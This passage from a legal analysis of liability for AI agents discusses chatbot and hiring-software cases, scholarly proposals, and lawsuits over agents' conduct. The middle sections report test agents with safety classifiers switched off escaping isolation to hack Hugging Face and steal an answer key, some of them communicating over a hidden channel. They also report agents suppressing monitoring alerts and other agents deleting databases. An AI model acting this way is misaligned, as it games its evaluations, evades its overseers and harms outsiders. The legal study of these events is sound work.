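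*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how direct attribution usually works. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, which cost C$1,640.36 by the fares listed in the decision. He applied for the reduced fare within days and was refused.

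Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but under agency law a principal is normally liable for its agents. The tribunal called Air Canada's attempt to treat the chatbot as a separate legal entity "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

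The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt also had to show carelessness. The tribunal found it without identifying a careless employee or a test the airline had skipped. It relied on the wrong answer and on the airline's failure to explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. This comes close to liability without fault. The award included C$650.88 in damages for a purely financial loss, which product liability would not normally cover.

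The tribunal attributed the statement to the company that deployed the chatbot for its customers. It did not discuss who had built the chatbot, and nothing in its reasoning would make a separate developer liable. Small-claims decisions also do not bind other courts, including American ones.

### Workday's hiring software

An American case has gone further against a software supplier. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Derek Mobley to sue Workday for discrimination, although Workday was not the employer. Workday sells companies a platform for processing job applications. Mobley, an African American man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it from 2017 onwards and never got one. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

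The federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In a case against Workday, Judge Rita Lin held that a supplier is such an agent when employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, even if software does the rejecting. In an earlier case, an outside administrator had calculated retirement benefits from tables that gave men more than women. Lin reasoned that, under Workday's argument, that administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

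She also asked Workday's lawyer about a supplier that secretly designs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the employer did not know and the supplier were not liable either, nobody would be liable.

The "agent" in this ruling is Workday, the company, so the ruling is consistent with comment e. The software remains a tool, and the court treated its rejections as Workday's own conduct. Lin also explained that a spreadsheet company is not an employer's agent when the employer uses its program to filter out applicants over forty, and neither is an email provider when the employer emails the rejections, because neither program takes part in the decision.

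Mobley did not need to prove that the software was defective. Under the disparate-impact rule, a plaintiff initially has to show only that a specific hiring practice disproportionately harms a protected group, though an employer can still defend the practice as necessary for the business. Intentional discrimination is harder to prove. Although Lin had attributed the rejections to Workday, she dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims because Mobley had alleged no facts showing that Workday intended this result.

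The case has continued on that basis:

- In May 2025, the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over forty to join his age claim. Workday had speculated that there might be hundreds of millions of them, according to HR Dive.
- On 22 June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss claims under California's discrimination statute. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability depended on its customers' liability. Under that statute, Workday answers for its own conduct.
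- In July 2026, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, which tracks the case.

No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. Workday told HR Dive that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control. If the evidence supports that, the agency theory fails because the employers did not delegate the decision.

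*Mobley* is the closest an American court has come to treating an AI system's act as the supplier's own, but its reasoning applies only when a statute covers agents, the delegated task is one the statute regulates, and the wrong does not depend on intent. An AI agent that screens tenants or loan applicants might meet those conditions, depending on the statute. The email agent probably would not, because the accounting firm owes the client a duty of confidence, and delegating mailbox cleanup does not obviously pass that duty on to the builder.

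### Four proposals and one leaked file

Legal scholars have suggested several ways to deal with acts that no person chose. The email agent is a useful test of them because the client did not choose the agent, the loss may be financial, and perhaps nobody was careless.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin note that many legal rules depend on intent, and that AI programs do not have intentions as people do. They would instead apply objective standards, which ask how a reasonable person would have behaved. They also argue that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used software instead of a human agent. A careful assistant asked to tidy a mailbox would not have sent a client's file to a stranger, so the accounting firm would be liable, as it would be for a careless assistant. Their approach closes the gap that the tool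 rule leaves.

Under this proposal, a firm would have to pay whenever its agent made an error that no careful person would make, even if the agent made fewer mistakes overall. Suppose a human assistant misdirects one email in 5,000 and the agent one in 100,000. The firm would still have to pay for such errors, though the agent is twenty times safer. Employers already pay for the rare careless slips of excellent employees, which weakens the objection a critic could raise that software may make fewer mistakes than people. What the proposal means for the builder is less clear. Ayres and Balkin consider whether a company took reasonable steps to reduce its system's risks, which leads back to something like a design claim.

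Yao would first classify the interaction between the person and the system. In pure tool use, the person controls each step and ordinary product law applies. In collaborative planning, the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and the person carries it out. In autonomous drift, the agent replaces the goal with one that nobody approved. Courts would classify the harmful step from the log by asking four questions:

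1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of logged steps connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example because it was irreversible or affected an outsider?

If the log shows that the email agent was trying to move the file to the firm's archive and confused two addresses, it was pursuing the firm's goal by a bad means. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, whose methods are usually not the client's responsibility, so liability would tend to fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent act without adequate limits. If the log shows no connection between tidying and sending, Yao treats the agent like an employee on a frolic. The user is then no longer vicariously liable, and the developer is strictly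 liable for a design defect because the agent had no mechanism that made it check its course with the user.

The four questions are a good way to organise evidence, but the frolic comparison is weak. DeMott rejects it outright, and an employee on a frolic remains personally liable, whereas software has no money to pay damages. Yao fills that gap with product liability, so the client would still need a design claim and would again have to show a kind of harm that product law covers. In California, a firm that denies responsibility because its agent abandoned the task also comes close to the autonomy defence that section 1714.46 forbids. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against decided cases, and that the companies most likely to be sued control the logs. Courts could respond by presuming that missing records would have hurt the company that should have kept them.

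Herbosch thinks such reclassification is mostly unnecessary, since AI poses few problems that are new to tort law. He distinguishes between people who choose to rely on AI, such as a driver in an autonomous vehicle, and people who are unknowingly exposed to it, such as a hospital patient. The accounting firm is like the driver and the client is like the patient. Ordinary rules would let the client sue the firm for carelessness and the builder for carelessness or a defect.

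Herbosch compares the difficulty of proving what an AI system caused with medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure that better treatment would have saved the patient. Some states compensate patients for the lost chance of recovery. The design studio in the earlier example would lose under the usual standard, because a better-trained model would have avoided only 15 of 40 deletions. If a court extended the lost-chance rule to its case, the studio would receive $37,500 for a $100,000 loss.

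Under these rules, the client may still recover nothing if the firm and the builder were both careful. Herbosch would accept some gaps because he judges liability by its economic effects, and a developer that pays for all the harm its system causes but receives only part of the benefit may supply too little of a useful system. That concern is fair for a medical system that saves lives, but less persuasive for the email agent, since the firm and the builder receive most of the benefit while the client bears the risk.

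Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would extend the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to the most advanced AI systems. Under that rule, a company that blasts rock with explosives pays for the physical damage even if it took every precaution. Under the third Restatement's volume on physical harm, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Weil argues that training and deploying these AI systems qualifies because nobody knows how to make them reliably safe. In negligence cases, courts usually consider whether a developer skipped a precaution, and rarely whether it should have released the system at all. Weil also wants punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to disaster, since no company could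 pay for a catastrophe afterwards.

The client would gain nothing from this, because a leaked file is not physical harm and tidying a mailbox is not dangerous in the way blasting is. Weil's proposal targets much worse events, such as an agent disabling a hospital's equipment. Even there, the developer could argue that millions of people use similar systems every day, and Weil could answer that few companies train them. Courts would have to decide whether the activity is using AI or building the most powerful models, which the rule's text does not settle. A judge might prefer to leave that choice to legislators, some of whom have proposed strict liability in bills. Like a design claim, the proposal would make the developer liable for its own conduct, not the agent's.

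### Comparison with design-defect claims

The first row shows what would follow if courts treated AI agents as employees, which they currently do not. The row on dangerous activities shows what would follow if a court accepted Weil's argument.

| Route | What the plaintiff must prove | Who is liable | Which harms it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent as employee | The agent did, within its task, what would be a tort by a person | Whoever controls how the agent works | Whatever that tort covers |
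| Agent as tool | A wrong by the user, with the agent's act counted as the user's | Usually the deployer | Whatever that wrong covers, including broken contracts |
| Supplier as the employer's agent | The employer delegated hiring decisions, and the results were discriminatory | The supplier, and often the employer | Lost job opportunities |
| Company's own statement | The statement was wrong and careless, and the plaintiff reasonably relied on it | The company that presented it as its own | Financial loss |
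| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity qualifies, and the harm came from what makes it dangerous | Whoever carries on the activity | Physical harm |
| Design defect | A defect that caused the harm, in most states with a safer alternative | The builder and sellers, sometimes the model developer | Bodily injury and damage to other property |

Some of these routes also depend less on the developer's internal records than a design claim does. In June 2026, according to Law360, Lin ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, but Mobley can still try to prove his case by showing who was rejected.

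Direct attribution suits financial losses better than product law does, but it usually attributes the act to the deployer. That works for the client, who can sue the accounting firm for breach of confidence and has little need to sue the builder unless the firm cannot pay. The studio is worse off because it was the deployer, and the tool rule treats it as having deleted its own files. It can sue the builder only over the design or the contract.

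## What have lawsuits over things agents actually did argued so far?

An outsider is better placed than the design studio when the company that built an agent also ran it. Most of the early lawsuits over agents' real actions arose from one such case, the July 2026 attack on the AI hub Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

While testing how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the classifiers, filters that normally stop them from pursuing dangerous hacking. It meant to keep the agents in an isolated environment, but they got out and reached the internet. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that the agents entered Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote in a letter on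 the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) that the aim was to steal an answer key and cheat on the test.

Accounts of how long the attack took differ, partly because they measure different things. California's attorney general puts the whole attack at roughly two and a half days in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a Ballard Spahr legal alert, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) count about 17,000 actions in under two days. The fifteen attorneys general wrote only of a "multi-day" intrusion. The shortest figure, under 13 hours, comes from OpenAI's technical report and covers only the stage in which the agents went from running code on a single part of Hugging Face's system to controlling several clusters of its servers.

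Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that sued OpenAI in September, puts the number of attacking agents at about 700. LASST also says about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). California's complaint refers to "hundreds" of agents in its opening pages, and *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the complaint also gives a figure of about 700.

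OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. Sources disagree about when the agents first got out. Cohen and colleagues, writing on 3 August, give 9 July. LASST, which drew on detailed reports that OpenAI and the research nonprofit METR published on 26 August, gives 26 May. The earlier date would be worse for OpenAI because the company would have had longer to notice.

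Anthropic then reviewed its test records and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. It blamed a configuration error that had left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no connection.

### LASST v. OpenAI

Hugging Face has not joined any of these suits. LASST filed its complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because the obvious plaintiff was doing nothing, for what he called "structural reasons", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

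The suit relies on California's computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for code such as a virus.

Section 502 lets the owner or lessee of a hacked computer sue for compensation, but LASST is neither. It therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice for breaking another law. The plaintiff must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association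 had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. OpenAI could answer that LASST exists to brief people about AI risks.

LASST is seeking an injunction, not damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly entering computers without authorisation, directly or through agents it develops, deploys, modifies or uses. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and there is no reported ruling on the claim.

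LASST attributes the agents' conduct directly to OpenAI. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes its central proposition: "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." LASST stresses in its complaint that OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents, which fits the rule that software is the tool of whoever uses it. LASST also cites section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, but even if that section rules out the autonomy defence, LASST must still prove every element of section 502, including knowledge. OpenAI could also argue that section 1714.46 doesn't apply, because it covers AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff" and OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face.

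LASST has two kinds of evidence about knowledge, one of which comes from the agents. METR found that some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their written reasoning, and that another called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". This evidence is striking but may prove little, because the law normally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work but has no equivalent rule for what its software writes.

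LASST also alleges that on 5 July OpenAI took offline part of the test environment that the agents had compromised, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the allegation as a failure to rein in agents that OpenAI knew were out of control. If LASST can show that employees understood when the tests resumed that the agents could still get out, it has a serious argument that OpenAI knowingly caused what followed. If the employees thought they had fixed the problem, they may have been careless, but they did not act knowingly.

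California's definition of "knowingly" helps LASST a little, because a defendant has to know the relevant facts but not that the conduct is illegal. It is hard to decide which facts are relevant. OpenAI may have known that its agents might enter somebody's computer without knowing that they were entering Hugging Face's.

### Why the federal hacking law fits agents badly

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is harder to apply. Cohen and colleagues go through its main offences, each of which includes a mental element:

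- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it
- accessing a computer without authorisation, with intent to defraud
- knowingly sending code and intentionally causing damage with it
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage

Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation may also sue, subject to further conditions. The law's drafters had people in mind, and no court has decided how to assess intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

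Cohen and colleagues suggest that a plaintiff could use the last offence on the list by arguing that a company is reckless if it tells a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, removes its safeguards and leaves it some connection to the outside world. That is a plausible description of recklessness, but the word "recklessly" in the statute applies to the damage, and the access still has to be intentional. Being reckless about what the model might do does not by itself show that the company intended the access.

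In both precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite, the defendant chose the act at issue. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers. Robert Morris had not meant to cause the damage, but he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a judge in Georgia accepted that Porsche might be liable for a remote software update that damaged customers' vehicles. Porsche had chosen to send the update. Cohen and colleagues conclude that both the "rogue AI" and the "human hubris" accounts of the incident support liability, but OpenAI did not choose to enter Hugging Face's servers, so neither case supports that conclusion as much as they suggest.

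A plaintiff could try to prove intent by arguing that OpenAI was practically certain its agents would break into outside systems, since the law often treats that degree of certainty as intent. This would be hard to show for the July 2026 incident, but easier for each later one if the company keeps running similar tests without fixing the cause. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to judge AI by how a reasonable person would have behaved would remove the problem, but the Act is a criminal statute, and judges are reluctant to read criminal statutes broadly.

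On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing the US Attorney General to prioritise prosecutions of people who use AI to enter or damage computers illegally. The order can change how often prosecutors bring such cases, but they still have to prove the same elements. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons before relaxing any safeguard, because a documented risk analysis can rebut a charge of recklessness. The same document could be used against a company that identified the danger and went ahead anyway.

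### Amazon v. Perplexity

Intent is much easier to prove when a developer wants its agent to access a computer system against the owner's orders. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in federal court in California over Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued under the federal hacking law and section 502, alleging that Perplexity disguised the assistant as an ordinary browser and kept sending it after Amazon had told the company to stop. Perplexity replied that the assistant needs no separate permission because it acts for the customer, who is entitled to use the account.

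In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, finding that Amazon was likely to show that Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit had taken a similar view in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where a company kept collecting data from Facebook with users' consent after Facebook had ordered it to stop. Chesney's order is modest authority because it was only a preliminary view of the case, and the Ninth Circuit temporarily put it on hold later in March at Perplexity's request.

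Perplexity intended its agent to enter the accounts but disputes that it lacked authorisation. OpenAI's agents plainly had no authorisation, and the dispute is about whether anyone at OpenAI knew or intended what they were doing. Amazon's case supports direct attribution, because it treats the assistant's visits as Perplexity's own access even though a customer requested each one. But the case offers little guidance on an agent that goes wrong, because a browser assistant that visits a shop on its developer's instructions has done nothing unexpected.

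Amazon's claim does not depend on whether Comet was well designed, because a perfectly reliable shopping assistant would infringe Amazon's rights just as much, and perhaps more often.

### The states' inquiries and People v. OpenAI

State officials acted before any private plaintiff did. On 3 August, the fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company might have violated state and federal laws, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of documents and to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so safely. They called OpenAI's products dangerous but made no claim about product defects.

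California, which had not signed the letter, subpoenaed OpenAI in September. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the Hugging Face attack, according to a BBC report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Neither of the suit's two claims requires the court to treat the agents' acts as OpenAI's own.

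One claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means, roughly, a condition that harms health or interferes with the use of property and affects a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that anyone whose computer is connected to the internet is at risk and should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments. Courts have applied nuisance law to dangerous products before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the California Court of Appeal upheld a finding that three companies had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. The finding depended on what the companies knew and did, not on whether the paint was defective.

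Unlike lead paint, which stays on the wall, the attack on Hugging Face ended in July. The state has to show a continuing danger that the court can remove. Its best evidence is that, according to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But that number doesn't show how many of those agents reached an outsider's computer. Boone adds that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI can point in response to changes it has made since July.

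The other claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, is partly about what OpenAI told people. Bonta alleges that the company promised robust monitoring and secure test environments while ignoring its own internal policies. This part of the claim concerns the company's own statements, so who or what carried out the attack matters only as evidence that those statements were false.

The state wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, and the profits OpenAI made from the alleged practices. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, it also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost, and asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. The size of those penalties depends on what counts as one violation:

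| If one violation is | Approximate number | Penalty per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 |
| An agent that took part in the attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| An action taken during the attack | 17,000 | $42.5 million |

These totals are illustrations, and a court might choose a different unit, such as each misleading statement. Even the largest is small for a company of OpenAI's size, so the injunction and the claim to profits are the more serious threats.

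OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Pointing to other labs is a weak defence to a nuisance claim, because the problem is still dangerous even if every lab has it, but it may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry.

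Bonta has insisted that people are responsible for what happened. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that he refused at his press conference to "pass off the blame to machines". The complaint argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Although the complaint calls the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", which sounds like direct attribution, its theory holds OpenAI responsible for its own decisions, as in a negligence case.

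### Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic and others

Four advocacy groups filed a broader suit in the same court on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The groups are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, and their lawyers include Whitmer of LASST. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, makes claims only under that law.

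The groups begin with the Hugging Face incident, then allege that agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, entered an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia and got past a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. They attribute the last two incidents to Anthropic's models. The groups argue that the companies cannot reliably control their systems, know this, and continue to make them more capable. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own statements, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

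The groups seek an injunction, and no court has ruled on the claims. The companies' responses were not yet due in early December because California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint.

Unlike LASST's complaint, this one says that frontier systems are "autonomously breaking the law" and that they acted without human control. That description supports the argument that nobody can make the systems safe, but it is hard to reconcile with any claim that depends on what a company knew or intended at the time. A company accused of knowingly hacking a database could quote the passage in its defence, though section 1714.46 would stop it from using autonomy alone as an excuse. The groups would avoid much of this difficulty if they persuaded a judge that the companies' decision to keep developing the systems is unfair.

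The plaintiffs' main legal risk is the breadth of the injunction they seek. A judge can order a company to stop entering other people's computers, but may be unwilling to decide whether an entire industry should stop or slow its work. A single injunction would also have to fit past incidents that involved different models, companies and safeguards.

### Why the complaints leave out design defects

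None of the suits over an agent's intrusion has a design-defect count:

| Suit | Claims | Design-defect count? |
|---|---|---|
| LASST v. OpenAI | Unfair competition, based on the state hacking law | No |
| People v. OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | No |
| Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic | Unfair competition | No |
| Amazon v. Perplexity | Federal and state hacking laws | No |
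| Florida v. OpenAI | Ten counts, mainly about ChatGPT | Yes |

Plaintiffs who sue over conversations, by contrast, do plead design defect. In *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a man with bipolar disorder sues over ChatGPT's replies. His first claim is design defect, followed by a negligence version of the same claim. He also pleads unfair competition, so plaintiffs can combine the two theories.

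The difference may be because OpenAI had not distributed the experimental model to customers, which probably rules out strict product liability but leaves open a negligence claim.

The type of loss explains more. The attack exposed confidential information and must have cost Hugging Face time and money, but no injuries have been reported. The economic loss rule limits recovery for such losses under product law. The hacking statutes were written to cover them, and section 502 even lets a computer's owner recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered it. If Hugging Face sued, it would have little reason to begin with product law.

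These suits rely on the Unfair Competition Law instead of design-defect claims mainly because of who is suing. A person injured by a product normally sues for compensation, but LASST, the four advocacy groups and California don't claim to have been hacked. They want to change what AI companies do in future, and the law lets them seek an injunction without proving a defect, a safer alternative or any physical harm.

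Florida's suit helps test these explanations because it is also a state's action against OpenAI. OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* lists its counts, which include strict liability for design defect and failure to warn, negligence, public nuisance, misrepresentation and unfair trade practices. Having a state as plaintiff therefore doesn't rule out a design claim. In June, Florida had a product that the public used and allegations that it had harmed its users, both of which California lacked in November. The contrast supports the explanations based on distribution and physical harm, but two suits are weak evidence because Florida's lawyers may simply prefer to plead more theories.

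Because OpenAI ran the agents itself, Hugging Face could also criticise it directly for deciding to run the tests, for how it isolated them and for failing to watch them.

Much of California's complaint would still fit into a design case. California faults OpenAI for omitted safeguards, an exploitable test environment and poor monitoring, each of which suggests a safer alternative. Leaving the classifiers on would probably have prevented the attack, but it would have defeated the purpose of a test of hacking ability. A properly isolated network and an alarm that someone responded to would have let OpenAI run the same test with less risk to outsiders. But a court would probably treat these as arguments about how carefully OpenAI ran an experiment, not about the design of a product.

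### The nearest thing to a design claim over an agent's act

No reported suit squarely alleges that a design defect caused an agent's autonomous act. Two come close.

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI began over ChatGPT's conversations. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that the state called ChatGPT a defective product and sought to hold Altman personally responsible. On 28 September, after the Hugging Face attack, Florida's attorney general, who had also signed the August letter, asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. The request brings concerns about how OpenAI develops its models into the lawsuit. But the existing design-defect counts are about ChatGPT, and a defect in a chatbot's conversations would not show that an unreleased hacking model was defective. Florida would have to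 connect the two or rely on its nuisance and negligence claims.

The other is a private suit reported in Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*. The dispute includes what appears to be a contract that the chatbot "attempted to sign", which is an act rather than bad legal advice. Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, expects the court to weigh the alleged defect against how a fix would affect the product, which is close to the risk-utility test. She thinks the underlying question is whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers.

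The business owner would have a better design argument about the attempted signature than about the advice. The library comparison is weak for the signature because libraries do not sign things for their readers, and a safer system could require the user's confirmation before it signs anything. The advice is harder to fix because a rule that stopped ChatGPT from discussing legal problems would remove something many people find useful. But the business owner's loss is likely to be purely financial, so the economic loss rule could defeat the claim even if the missing confirmation step was a defect.

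## How do new statutes and bills answer the question?

Two rules obstruct most claims over what AI agents do. The economic loss rule excludes financial losses from product liability law, and the hacking statutes require proof of what a person knew or intended. Legislators can change both rules. California's ban on the autonomy defence changed neither, but the European Union has rewritten its product liability law, and members of the US Congress have put forward three proposals since September 2025.

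### Software as a product in Europe

Lawyers long disputed whether software was a product under the EU's 1985 product liability rules. The EU's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) ends the dispute by including software in its definition of a product. The definition applies however the software is delivered, so it covers both hosted and installed agents. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists software as a service and AI systems among the products covered.

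DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* highlights recital 13, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Directive's articles. The recital treats software developers, including AI developers, as manufacturers. A company whose model is built into someone else's agent makes a component, and it is liable alongside the application builder if a defect in the model made the agent defective.

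The Directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) asks who should pay when a business builds an agent on an open model and the agent causes harm. If volunteers released the model for free and the victim is a private individual, the Directive makes the business pay.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to show carelessness or propose a safer design. Judges consider the product's foreseeable uses and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Such learning therefore counts towards finding a defect, whereas Matthew Scherer suggested in 2016 that an American court might treat it as a superseding cause.

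### Defects that arise later, and proof

Under American product law, courts usually consider whether the defect existed when the product left the seller. Under the Directive, if the manufacturer keeps control of a product, courts assess the product's safety as of when that control ends. A manufacturer keeps control if it can still supply software updates, as the developer of a hosted agent always can.

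If a March update makes an agent delete files more readily, the builder can't defend itself by pointing out that the version it released in January was safe. The builder is also responsible for failing to supply an update needed to keep the agent safe, for example after attackers find a new way to hide instructions in web pages.

The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the Directive makes each step easier:

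- Once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
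- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes causation.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The last presumption seems written for AI, but its value will vary by country. German judges normally have to be firmly convinced of a fact, so having to show only that it is "likely" would help claimants there. Irish judges ask only whether something is more likely than not, which leaves little room for a lower standard. The rule on obvious malfunctions would cover an agent that empties a disk when asked to read out a calendar. It probably would not cover one that deletes the wrong folder while clearing space, so the claimant would need the company's logs and test records.

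Companies keep some defences, and the most relevant for agents is that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence would be hard to use for mistaken deletions, since developers already know that agents make them.

### Could PocketOS use the Directive?

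PocketOS, the car rental software company whose production database an agent deleted, could not claim under the Directive because only natural persons can. The Directive also would not have covered its data, which was used for professional purposes.

The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. A freelance photographer whose laptop holds family pictures and clients' portraits could claim for the laptop if an agent ruined it, and for the family pictures if an agent erased them, but not for the portraits. The design studio's claim would fail for the same reasons as PocketOS's.

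If a woman loses family photographs and a specialist recovers them for €900, she can claim the €900 from the agent's builder. If she had a free backup, she has probably lost nothing that the Directive covers, although national law may compensate her for distress. A cap on liability in the builder's terms doesn't bind her. If a cloud provider's careless design also contributed to the loss, she can still collect the full €900 from the builder, which then has to settle with the provider how to split it. Her own carelessness can reduce the award.

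Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't qualify on their own, so the Directive covers neither the 400 chairs that an agent ordered by mistake nor the accounting client's leaked file. The client might have a claim under the EU's data protection law, which provides compensation for unlawful handling of personal data. Businesses have to rely on contracts and on national rules about fault. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases but abandoned it in 2025.

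The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write the rules into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It is unclear how many of the 27 will meet that deadline. In a country that misses it, a victim can't rely on the Directive directly against a private company. Judges there must read existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state for the delay.

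### The AI LEAD Act

The closest American counterpart is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced that September. It would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems. It would also define every AI system as a product, which would end the argument that ChatGPT or a coding agent is a service.

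A claimant could win by proving any one of four things:

1. The developer was careless in designing the system, and this caused the harm.
2. The developer was careless about instructions or warnings.
3. The system did not match an express promise about it.
4. The system was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition when sold or distributed, even if the developer took all possible care.

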